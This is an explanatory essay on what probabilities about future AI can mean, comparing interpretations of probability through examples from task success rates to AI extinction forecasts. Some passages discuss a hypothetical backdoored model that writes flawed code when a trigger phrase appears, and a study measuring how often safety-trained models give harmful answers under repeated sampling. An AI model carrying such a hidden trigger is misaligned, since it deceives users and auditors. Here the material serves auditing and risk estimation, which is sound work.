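# Objective and subjective probability for AI outcomes that have not yet occurred

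## What a probability about future AI can mean

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules such numbers obey. What the numbers describe is another matter, and philosophers have argued for more than a century over whether they report features of the world, somebody's opinion, or the support that evidence lends to a claim. For dice and insurance tables the dispute rarely changes the answer. For artificial intelligence it often does, because people put probabilities on things about AI that nobody has observed. Four examples cover the range:

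- (A) An existing model has solved 900 of 1,000 tasks of a certain kind and now attempts one more. Will it succeed?
- (B) A released model has, or lacks, a disposition that no test has brought out, say a habit of writing flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The model's weights, the stored numbers that govern its behaviour, already settle the matter. Nobody knows which way.
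- (C) The year is 2022. Will an AI system reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by a given date?
- (D) Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?

Forecasters answered C in a 2022 tournament of 169 subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

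Answers to D range much more widely. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against giving such probabilities, collects several: roughly 95–100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk; 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; 0% from the investor Marc Andreessen; and a mean of about 14% among surveyed AI researchers. Some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the 2022 tournament defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000, so an outcome with a few thousand survivors would count.

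### The rules

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. No probability is below 0. The probability that some possible outcome occurs is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. A fair die therefore lands on an even number with probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. By the same rule, a forecaster in 2022 who gave 7% to a first AI gold medal in 2024 and 8% to a first one in 2025 had to give 15% to a first gold in either year.

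The probability axioms leave the starting numbers almost entirely open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. Someone may give extinction 10% or 99%, as long as they give survival the remaining 90% or 1%. Even Andreessen's 0% satisfies the axioms, though the Cosmos Institute calls it a logical impossibility, arguing that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested. The figure does violate regularity, an extra requirement that everything possible get a probability above 0, but philosophers disagree on whether rationality demands it.

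### What the number describes

On the frequency reading, a probability is the proportion of a set of similar cases, called a reference class, in which an outcome occurs. For A this gives 90%. That figure describes the thousand attempts as a group. The next attempt will either succeed or fail, so its own frequency will be 1 or 0. Richard von Mises, who replaced actual counts with the limit a frequency would approach in an endless series, held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. He would have had to hold the same for a single run of a model. (His critics reply that every observed series is finite, so on his definition probability statements never apply to anything real.) A strict frequentist can give no number for D, because the years to 2100 will happen only once, there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI, and people dispute which past events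 are similar enough to count (the reference class problem).

Others take a probability to be a physical tendency, or propensity. Charles Sanders Peirce compared the "would-be" of a die to a person's habit. Karl Popper attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die, and he wanted the idea to make sense of probability statements about a single radium atom. In A, the arrangement is the model, its settings and the kind of task. The 900 successes are evidence of how strong the tendency is, but they could mislead, just as a fair coin can land heads in nine of ten tosses.

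Propensity theorists disagree about D. Some attach propensities only to conditions that can recur, so on their view D again has no probability. Others allow a tendency on a single occasion, so the present state of the world may have some definite tendency towards extinction by 2100. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test claims about single-occasion tendencies. Survival in 2100, for example, would be compatible with a propensity for extinction of 1% or of 80%. David Lewis tried to do without propensities by identifying chances with the probabilities in whichever theory of the universe best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what actually happens. On his account, D has a chance only if that theory supplies one, and nobody can currently check whether it does.

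On the third reading, the probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti proposed to measure someone's credence in an event by the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. This proposal also gives a reason to obey the probability axioms, because credences that violate them can lead to a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book. Suppose the forecaster with 7% on 2024 and 8% on 2025 gives only 10% to the two years together. An opponent sells them the two single-year bets for 0.15 and buys the combined bet from them for 0.10. The payouts cancel whatever happens at the Olympiad, so the forecaster loses 0.05 to the opponent.

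Someone who bets that AI will end the world could not collect their winnings if they were right. The same was true of a man in Britain who, before the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Defenders of the betting approach therefore ask only what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not they ever place it.

This reading allows credences to diverge. Orthodox subjectivists in de Finetti's tradition require only that a person obey the axioms and update properly on new evidence. Someone with peculiar enough starting opinions could know the model's whole record in A and still give the next task 20%. For D, 95% and 10% are both permissible. People at least agree that the published figures for D are credences. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal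 article on the 2022 tournament, labels them that way in its title. It reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either specialists or superforecasters towards the other side.

An evidential probability, finally, is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. On this reading, the person who says 20% in A has misjudged what 900 successes in 1,000 support. D would also have an answer: everything now known about AI supports extinction by 2100 to some degree, and everyone who has published a number may have got it wrong. The difficulty is measuring that degree. Timothy Williamson, the best-known recent defender of evidential probabilities, refuses to give a procedure for measuring them and thinks it is misguided to demand one. Frank Ramsey, who did much to found the subjective theory, objected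 a century ago that he could not perceive any such relations between evidence and claims, and that people who said they perceived them disagreed about them.

### Two things "objective" can mean

Someone who asks whether a probability is objective may be asking whether it describes a feature of the world, such as a frequency or a chance, or whether any reasonable person with the same evidence would have to assign it. People often confuse these two questions, which can have different answers.

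Suppose a safety team has ten models and has planted a hidden trigger in three of them. An auditor receives one of the ten, chosen by a fair lottery, and knows all of this. Before the draw, the chance of picking a model with a trigger was 0.3. Under a rule that Lewis named the Principal Principle, a person who knows that the chance of an event is *x*, and has no other information bearing on the outcome, should believe in the event to degree *x*, so 0.3 was also the right credence. After the draw, that chance no longer exists, because the model either has the trigger or does not, and no physical feature of it corresponds to 0.3. The auditor should still give 0.3. Announcing 0.8 without learning anything further would be a mistake, and the auditor could not defend it as a personal view. The number is objective only in the sense that the evidence requires it.

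Chance can also be higher than evidential probability. In Williamson's example, a proposed law of nature is true, so its chance of being true is 1, but present evidence is strongly against it. Everyone might also be irrationally certain of a claim despite the evidence against it. Chance, evidential probability and credence can therefore have three different values for the same claim.

The Cosmos Institute's case against numbers for D depends on leaving out one of these readings. Its essay divides probability into subjective and objective, and takes "objective" to mean how often something happens over many repetitions. Extinction does not repeat, so on this view every figure for it is subjective and constrained only by internal consistency. But the essay also defines subjective probability as the degree of *rational* belief given the available evidence, which is far stricter and close to the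 evidential reading. Its most persuasive example is a room of cardiologists who see the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. That spread is alarming because shared scans should narrow the answer, and we can see this without knowing any frequency. The essay may still be right that the evidence on extinction is too thin to select a number, but that conclusion needs an argument about the evidence, since it does not follow from the event's being unique.

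Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denying that any probability is a property of the world. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which someone selects a few features of a situation and feeds them into a model, which may be as simple as a look-up table. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably classed her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and read off the frequency for that group. A different classification could have given a different number. Even the 1/6 probability that a die lands on a given face comes from considering the die's symmetry and ignoring how it is thrown.

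The argument is hard to dismiss when applied to A, because the 90% depends on somebody's decision about which tasks are "of the same kind". Some probabilities are still better than others, though. Höltgen judges prediction methods by calibration, by which he means that the predicted number of events over a set of cases matches the number that occur. A method that gave a probability of 20% for each of the next thousand tasks would almost certainly fail this test.

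### Unobserved and undecided

Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses the example of a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" now expresses the flipper's ignorance. Likewise, B concerns an AI system's disposition, which is already settled even though people may speak of what the model "will turn out" to do. Höltgen makes the general point that a prediction need not concern the future, as long as the person or model making it has no access to the answer.

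C was different in 2022 because no inspection of existing systems could have revealed the July 2025 result, which depended on research that nobody had yet done. A better test of the model in B changes what people know about its disposition, but not the disposition itself. In C, and much more so in D, what people do beforehand helps decide the outcome, and the forecast can influence what they do.

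Statisticians draw a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in a process, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge about it. A contains both. If the model's true success rate is 90%, about one attempt in ten will fail however long anyone studies it, and that uncertainty is aleatory. But a record of 900 successes in 1,000 attempts is also about what a model with a true rate of 89% or 91% would produce. This uncertainty about the true rate is epistemic, and more trials reduce it. In B, whether the disposition exists is a purely epistemic question. If it exists but appears only once in 10,000 runs, there is also aleatory uncertainty about whether it will appear in the next run. C and D mix ignorance of what AI methods can do with accidents and decisions still to come.

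The boundary between randomness and ignorance is not fixed. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the casino's odds allowed, so part of what gamblers had taken for randomness was ignorance. Language model software likewise usually draws its "random" choices from a deterministic generator, so someone who knew the generator's state and every other detail of the computation could in principle predict the output. Philosophers disagree about whether a fully deterministic process can have chances strictly between 0 and 1. Lewis thought it could not, but Barry Loewer thinks it can, because the best theory of such a process may include a probability distribution over its starting conditions.

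### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' theorem governs how a probability should respond to evidence. In its ordinary form, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

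The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 gives odds of 3 to 7. The prior is the probability held before taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

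The auditor with the lottery-picked model starts at odds of 3 to 7 that the model has the trigger. Suppose a test exposes a trigger half the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then has probability 0.5 if the trigger is there and 1 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the odds fall to 3 to 14, a probability of about 18%. A second clean test halves the odds again, to 3 to 28, a probability of about 10%, but only if it would still catch half of the triggers that the first one missed. Running the same prompts again would probably miss the same trigger, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays almost the same.

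No lottery supplies the prior for the released model in B. Someone who starts at 50% and sees one clean result from the same test should move to 33%, while someone who starts at 2% should move to 1%. Their estimates still differ widely, even though they agree about the evidence and both apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

The likelihood ratio can also compare forecasters. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out how settling his disagreement with Yudkowsky over example C should change their relative credibility. If they began with equal weight, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if Christiano won. The first update is larger because a Yudkowsky win was the less expected result. Yudkowsky's probability was at least 16%, and a probability of about 8% for Christiano reproduces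 both ratios, since 16/8 is 2 and 92/84 is about 1.1. Christiano endorsed the method in general, but said it would be reasonable not to update much either way because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

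## Whether a one-off event has a probability of its own

A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to move a probability when evidence arrives, but the theorem does not supply the starting probability. The auditor with ten models could start from a lottery, and an insurer can start from claims records. Human extinction from AI by 2100 (example D) will happen once or not at all, and it is unclear whether any starting probability for it could be correct. This doubt is oldest among frequentists, who define a probability as a proportion in a series of similar events.

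In von Mises's theory, single events have no probability. A probability belongs to a "collective", a long series of events of one kind, and he could think of no collective that contained a particular battle, so the theory had no place for the probability of winning it. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) quotes his comparison with physics, where nobody applies the concept of work to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. Von Mises did not object to generals discussing their prospects, but he thought that a precise scientific concept covers less than the everyday word it comes from. He was open to other concepts of probability in other fields, and the published figures for D would need such a concept.

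Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, wanted to keep probabilities for single cases. He transferred the frequency in a long series to one member of the series and called the result a "fictitious" probability. If a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a kind of task, its next attempt has a fictitious probability of success of 90%. Hubert objects that the meaning of such a number is unclear as a physical fact about that one attempt. The number can still guide a bet, but every event belongs to many series with different frequencies, so the bettor needs to know which series to use.

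### Choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has adequate statistics. In example A, a model has solved 900 of 1,000 tasks. Suppose 100 of those tasks required a web browser, the model solved 60 of them, and the next task also requires a browser. The rule gives a 60% probability that the model will solve it. A still narrower class, such as browser tasks with exactly 212 words of instructions, may contain one past case or none, which is why the rule also requires adequate statistics.

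Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, turned the rule into a definition. Let K stand for everything a person knows. A statement S has probability *x* relative to K if four conditions hold:

1. According to K, S is true exactly when some individual thing or event, *i*, has some property P.
2. According to K, *i* belongs to a class *r*.
3. According to K, a proportion *x* of the members of *r* have P.
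4. If K also places *i* in another class with a different proportion, then according to K that other class contains all of *r*.

Under Condition 4, the 60% success rate for browser tasks overrides the 90% rate for all tasks, because the class of all tasks contains the browser tasks. But the next task might also be in Portuguese, and the model might have solved 49 of 50 Portuguese tasks. The 98% rate for Portuguese tasks then conflicts with the 60% rate for browser tasks, and neither class contains the other, so Condition 4 doesn't apply. If only two past tasks were in Portuguese and also required a browser, they are too few to resolve the conflict. Kyburg acknowledges that his definition yields no probability in such a case.

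He fixes this by allowing ranges in place of exact proportions, and by counting two ranges as conflicting only if neither lies inside the other. A class that nobody knows anything about gets the range from 0 to 1. Every statement then has a probability of some kind, including statements about events that seem unique.

Kyburg wanted this result because he thought the division between unique and repeatable events was untenable. Nobody can repeat a particular coin toss at a particular time and place. People treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned which details make no difference. Conversely, anyone who has known Kyburg's friend Sam for years has some idea how often he goes out on weeknights, even though whether he will be home this evening looks like a one-off question. The answer may depend on whether a good western is showing or Sam has a chemistry exam tomorrow, but Kyburg warns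 against treating the wealth of detail about Sam as an excuse for a wild guess.

Example D has past cases too, as soon as someone describes it in general terms. AI is a new technology, humans are a mammal species, and advanced AI may be a more capable kind of agent than humans are. Each description points to a different record:

- **New technologies.** People have adopted many thousands of technologies and none has wiped out humanity, so the frequency is 0.
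- **Species extinctions.** By the usual rough estimate, a mammal species lasts about a million years. That gives less than a 0.01% chance of extinction in the 75 years or so to 2100. But a little over 1% of mammal species have died out since 1500, many because of human activity, and that rate gives about 0.2%.
- **Transitions to a more capable kind of agent.** After *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* all disappeared. That is three out of three, or 100%. Adding the seven living species of great ape, which have survived so far, lowers it to three out of ten. The disappearances also took thousands of years, so this record says little about 2100 in particular.

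The fact that no technology has caused human extinction is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People can compile this record only if humanity has survived, so the record would show no human extinctions however dangerous technologies had been.

Reichenbach's rule does not determine which of these classes to use, because none of them contains another. Their overlap, new technologies that were also more capable agents than the dominant species of their time, has no past members. Under Kyburg's repaired definition, the proportion for the overlap lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and that whole range becomes the probability of D. D therefore has a probability in Kyburg's sense, but one that is no help in making decisions.

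### A problem for every interpretation

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects the other interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, though philosophers often treat it as a fatal objection to frequentism in particular. His running example is John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), whose chance of living to 61 seems to differ depending on which of these facts one uses.

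An evidential probability depends on which evidence someone considers and, in some versions, on the language used to state it. A propensity depends on which features count as part of the arrangement that produces the outcome. Orthodox subjectivists seem to avoid the problem because they require only coherent credences, but they then cannot explain why a person who gives 20% to the next task in A has a poor guide to action. Subjectivists who also require credences to follow known frequencies must say which frequencies. Hájek calls the accounts that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories of probability because they do not make clear why anyone should rely on probabilities when deciding what to believe or do.

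Hájek separates two forms of the problem. The metaphysical form concerns what is true. If Smith's probability of reaching 61 varies with the reference class, and no class is privileged, there seems to be no single probability that he reaches 61. Hájek's solution is to accept this and treat probability as relative, like speed. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is the real one. Similarly, Smith has one probability of survival given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman and another given that he also has consumption.

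Textbooks usually define a conditional probability as a ratio of unconditional ones:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek instead treats the conditional probability as basic. One reason is that it can have a definite value when the terms on the right do not. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that someone tosses it, is 1/2 even if there is no fact about how likely anyone is to toss it. Applied to D, this allows a probability of extinction given a certain kind of AI system and certain controls on its use, without requiring a probability that companies will build such a system or that governments will impose the controls.

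The epistemic form of the problem concerns what to believe, and Hájek concedes that his proposal does not remove it. Smith's doctor may know a hundred conditional probabilities of survival and still have to settle on one credence. Conditioning on everything known about Smith leads to a class whose only member is Smith. Jonathan Fuller proposed interpreting an individual patient's probability as a credence. Devanesan replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) that this does not resolve the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should inform the judgement. The same applies to D. Calling Hinton's 10–20% a credence clarifies what kind of number it is, but anyone forming their own credence still has to decide which parts of the past to learn from.

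### Chance on a single occasion

Popper was originally a frequentist. He changed his view because frequentism could not account for short sequences, such as a few throws of a fair die mixed in with many throws of a loaded one. He instead defined a sequence by the conditions that generate it, so that the probability belongs to those conditions and exists even if they occur only once.

Someone still has to specify the conditions. For A, they might be just the model and the type of task, or they might also include the wording of the prompt, the software tools available and the time allowed. The propensity may differ with each choice, so this is the reference class problem again, applied to arrangements instead of classes. A propensity theorist can avoid the choice by including the entire state of the world. D then has a propensity that doesn't depend on anyone's description, but the conditions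 will never recur, so no series of trials could reveal the propensity's value.

Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credence to a known chance, reads in his notation

Cr(A | Ch<sub>t</sub>(A) = *x* and E) = *x*.

Cr is a reasonable person's credence before they have any evidence, Ch<sub>t</sub>(A) is the chance of A at time *t*, and E is any other evidence that is admissible at *t*. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in A only by affecting credence about the chance of A. In the lottery that gave the auditor a 0.3 chance of drawing a model with a trigger, the history of the ten models is admissible, so someone who already knows that the chance is 0.3 should keep a credence of 0.3 after reading it. A reliable message from the future that names the winning ticket is inadmissible, and anyone who received it should change their credence even though the chance before the draw was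 0.3.

The principle also applies to people who are unsure of the chance. Their credence in A should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone evenly divided between a 1% and a 30% chance of extinction should have a credence of 15.5%. A single published figure for D could therefore be an honest estimate of an unknown chance.

The subscript *t* matters because chances change over time. The chance that an AI system would reach gold level at the Olympiad by the end of 2025 (example C) may have been low in 2022 and high on the morning of the contest. Afterwards it was 1. If a one-off event has a probability of its own, it has one at each moment, so two forecasters who gave different numbers at different times may both have been right.

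None of this shows that D has a chance. The view that grants chances most widely comes from David Albert and Barry Loewer, who developed Lewis's idea that chances are the probabilities in the best theory of the universe. According to Hubert's summary, their theory has three parts: the fundamental laws, which they take to be deterministic; the hypothesis that the universe began in a special, highly ordered state; and a probability distribution over the exact ways it could have done so. Albert aims to give a definite probability to every statement about the physical history of the world. Hubert's example is France defending its football World Cup title in 2022. D would also have a probability, equal to the weight, among the microscopic states that match the world's present large-scale condition, of those that lead to human extinction by 2100.

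Hubert doubts that this succeeds. The distribution assigns numbers to sets of starting conditions, and he thinks Albert and Loewer need a further argument to show that these numbers are probabilities, especially for events that occur once. Also, nobody could carry out the calculation in practice, so a forecaster who accepts the view can believe that D has a correct answer but gets no help in finding it.

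### Why a roulette wheel has stable odds

People know the odds for some deterministic systems, such as a roulette wheel, without knowing the exact starting conditions. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained how this is possible with an approach now called the method of arbitrary functions, which Eduard Hopf later extended.

A simplified roulette wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black. A fixed pointer marks the winning pocket when the wheel stops, and how far the wheel turns depends only on how hard the croupier pushes it.

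1. Physics settles the outcome. Each exact strength of push turns the wheel by an exact amount, so each push has a definite colour.
2. A slightly harder push carries the wheel one pocket further and changes the colour. If all the possible pushes are lined up from weakest to strongest, they form thin bands of alternating red and black. Pushes that turn the wheel between five and ten times fill 180 bands.
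3. No croupier can aim for a single band. Over an evening the pushes spread across many of them, perhaps most often around seven turns and less often on either side.
4. Neighbouring bands receive nearly equal shares of the pushes. Where pushes are becoming more common, a red band might receive 0.80% and the black band after it 0.82%. Past the peak, a red band might receive 0.82% and the next black band 0.80%. Most of these small differences cancel.
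5. Red therefore wins about half the time. For any spread of pushes with a single peak, the totals for red and black cannot differ by more than the share of the most popular band. If no band receives more than 2% of the pushes, the probability of red is between 49% and 51%.

Neither the position of the peak nor the exact shape of the curve matters to the argument. A strong croupier and a tired one produce almost the same odds. The method is named after this freedom to choose nearly any function to describe the pushes.

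The odds change under some conditions. In Hubert's example, a machine that tosses a coin in exactly the same way each time would always produce heads if it produced heads once. The argument also fails if the spread of pushes peaks on every red band and dips on every black one, a kind of distribution the philosopher Jacob Rosenthal calls "eccentric". It fails for very gentle pushes too, because they leave the wheel within a few pockets of where it started. Coin tossing has a similar limit. Hubert describes a diagram of all combinations of a coin's upward speed and spin, in which the regions for landing on the original face and on the other face have about the same total area, provided that neither the speed nor the spin is too small.

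Philosophers disagree about what the curve of pushes represents. Hubert points out that if it is a probability distribution, the method explains one probability by assuming another. Michael Strevens connects the curve to how often pushes of different strengths actually occur. Wayne Myrvold starts with credences and argues that people who disagree widely about the push will still arrive at almost the same credence in red, because the wheel's dynamics remove the effect of their disagreement. Hubert's own solution uses typicality. He argues that almost all possible initial conditions of the universe produce about half reds in a long series of spins, and he defines the probability of red as that typical long-run frequency. He accepts that this gives single events no objective probability and thinks they need a separate account.

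All of these accounts explain the wheel's probabilities mainly by its fine alternation of red and black, a physical feature that would be there whatever anyone believed.

One part of example A has a similar structure. The deterministic generator behind a language model's "random" choices starts from a number called a seed, and engineers design generators so that neighbouring seeds give unrelated results. On one fixed task, a model may therefore succeed for 90% of seeds in almost any large batch, however somebody picks it. The seed corresponds to the push, but no comparable process mixes the tasks that users bring to the model.

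Extinction may well depend on small accidents, such as whether a tired engineer notices a flaw. The roulette argument requires this sensitivity to small causes, but it also requires the proportion of red to be about the same in every stretch of the line. For D, there is good reason to think the corresponding proportion varies, because it probably depends heavily on how hard it is to control systems more capable than people. Suppose, for example, that extinction follows in 1% of the detailed ways history could go if control is easy, and in 50% if control is hard. Someone who gives "easy" a probability of 80% arrives at 10.8% for D, while someone who gives it 30% arrives at 35.3%. A similar disagreement about a roulette wheel's starting conditions would have almost no effect on the answer. The two people might still come to agree through evidence about how hard control is, but not through the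 dynamics of the process alone.

### Asteroids and AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) approach D by asking how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Apart from appealing to personal judgement, they see two ways to do it: induction from past cases and deduction from a trusted model. They argue that neither works for human extinction caused by AI.

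In their argument about induction, Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale according to how well past experience can guide a probability estimate. It is a very good guide to coin tosses. An insurer estimating a driver's accident risk can use data on drivers in the same city, then narrow the group by age or type of car. The estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which the insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is at the far end of the scale. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

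Narayanan and Kapoor say flatly that there is no reference class for AI extinction. But they immediately add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since there is never one correct class and the choice always comes down to the analyst's intuition. This considerable concession separates their position from that of von Mises, for whom a single battle had no probability at all, and from the Cosmos Institute's claim that only repeatable events have objective probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the estimates in this case are too unreliable to justify costly public policy, not that unique events can't have probabilities in principle. Their objection therefore depends partly on how much the estimates vary, and the classes considered above support them. A choice of data that shifts an insurer's estimate by a fifth shifts the estimate for D from 0 to 30% or more.

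Deduction can produce a probability without past cases if the model behind it is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor give a fictional example in which Sherlock Holmes says before a stakeout that the probability of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has deduced that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and he is uncertain only about which bust holds it.

The real example is asteroid impact, where scientists combine the two methods:

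1. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises.
2. They extend this relationship to impacts larger than any observed.
3. They estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, indicate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and destroy agriculture worldwide.
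4. They read off the frequency of impacts above that size.

To use round numbers, if impacts of some small size happen once a year and each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer, then impacts a million times as energetic are 8<sup>6</sup>, or about 260,000, times rarer. The probability of one in the next 75 years would be about 0.03%. Nobody has witnessed such an impact, but the estimate has a clear basis in observation and physics.

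The asteroid estimate therefore relies on a law that connects the unprecedented event to common ones. Someone could count minor AI accidents, but nobody has found a law that relates their frequency to that of extinction, and the worst outcomes may come about in a different way. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deductive attempts to estimate how much computation an AI system would need to match human abilities, which assume that it would need about as much as the human brain. They consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct figure would not indicate whether people would lose control of the system.

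A commenter on their essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Asteroids approach the Earth whatever people do, so scientists can calculate the risk if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a plan to deflect them would help. AI risk exists only because people build AI. It is also hard to imagine AI development continuing while all safety work stops, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development. An unconditional probability for D therefore combines the danger with people's response to it, which is another reason to prefer Hájek's conditional probabilities.

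Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecasting", is more optimistic about forecasting events without an exact precedent. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he discusses "Grexit", a Greek departure from the euro, which no country had left by 2015. He points out that one could still class Grexit broadly as a failed negotiation, more narrowly as a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or more narrowly still as a forced currency conversion. He defends the same approach for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

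This is a good answer to the claim that a forecaster has no evidence to use when an event has no precedent, but it does not show that the available classes will agree. Tetlock's three classes for Grexit all concern governments and institutions under pressure, and each has a number of known outcomes. The classes for D have much less in common, and the one most like D, the arrival of a more capable kind of agent, has only a handful of cases, all from prehistory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that Tetlock's approach may work for geopolitics, but argue that even the most unusual events on his list are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

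### What is left of the word "objective"

Höltgen, who treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, denies that even gambling odds are objective. A predictor *p* takes a simplified description *x* of the situation and an event A, and returns a number *p*(*x*, A). Someone has to choose both the description and the predictor. In a new casino game with an 8-sided and a 20-sided die, for example, a player who considers only the symmetry of the dice gets 1/8 × 1/20 = 1/160 for each pair of faces.

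Höltgen thinks the odds look like physical facts only because they hardly change when ordinary information comes in. He takes this point from Strevens, who wrote that stability gives such probabilities "the appearance of objectivity". The right information, such as readings from Thorp and Shannon's roulette device, would change them. Höltgen also does not think quantum physics can supply true odds for everyday purposes. Even if the world is fundamentally random, nobody could measure a coin's complete quantum state and calculate the odds from it, and those odds might be very different from 1/2.

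He also thinks Hájek's solution does not go far enough. Two mortality tables may give different figures for 50-year-old Englishmen with consumption, so naming the class does not determine the probability. He sees no real problem in this, because people can choose whichever method predicts the right number of events over the sets of cases they care about, and he proves that this kind of accuracy helps them make good decisions. The proposal works well for insurance. But D has no set of past outcomes on which to compare methods, and Höltgen himself says that for a few decisions with very high stakes, it is too much to hope that predictions will match outcomes in this way.

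His argument shows that a probability depends on a choice of description, but not that the person choosing can set the number. If a casino made the red pockets twice as wide as the black ones, red would come up about two-thirds of the time under almost any spread of pushes, and a gambler who kept betting as if the probability were 1/2 would lose money. The gambler chose to ignore the exact strength of the push, but the layout of the wheel determines the resulting probability.

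The word "objective" is still useful if objectivity is a matter of degree. The less a probability changes when competent people describe the case differently or use another reasonable method, the more objective it is. For the alternating wheel, the probability stays within about a percentage point of 1/2 unless someone times the spin with a device. For the Portuguese browser task, it could be 60%, 90% or 98%, and more trials of the same kind would narrow the range. For D, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, and no one can run more trials. Evidence can still require any reasonable person to hold a particular credence, as it did for the auditor after the draw.

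## Measured rates in AI systems and how far they extend

In examples A and B, unlike D, anyone with access to the model can run more trials. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random. If the weights, prompt and settings stay the same, only these draws vary between runs, so every possible answer has a fixed probability, and so does every kind of behaviour, such as solving a task or helping with a crime.

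The software can also skip the draws and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then gives the same answer every time, so a test run this way can miss uncommon behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, also scored 1.6% with greedy decoding, but 63.9% with repeated draws.

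A failure rate can also describe a population of prompts. With greedy decoding, each prompt either produces the failure or does not, so the rate is the proportion of prompts that do. The rate depends on how the tester chose the prompts. In ordinary use, both the prompts and the model's random draws vary, so a tester has to sample both.

### Estimating a rate

The model in A solved 900 of 1,000 tasks, so the estimated success rate is 90%. If the trials are independent, the standard error of an estimated rate *p* from *n* trials is

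√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from 88.1% to 91.9%. If many testers each ran 1,000 fresh trials and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. On the frequency reading, the 95% applies to this procedure and not to any single interval, which either contains the true rate or does not. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trials.

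The formula works badly for rare events, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width, so statisticians use exact methods in these cases. For 10 harmful answers in 10,000, an example from Angell and colleagues, the exact interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18% (their footnote misprints the upper limit). Even with 10,000 trials, the upper limit is almost four times the lower one.

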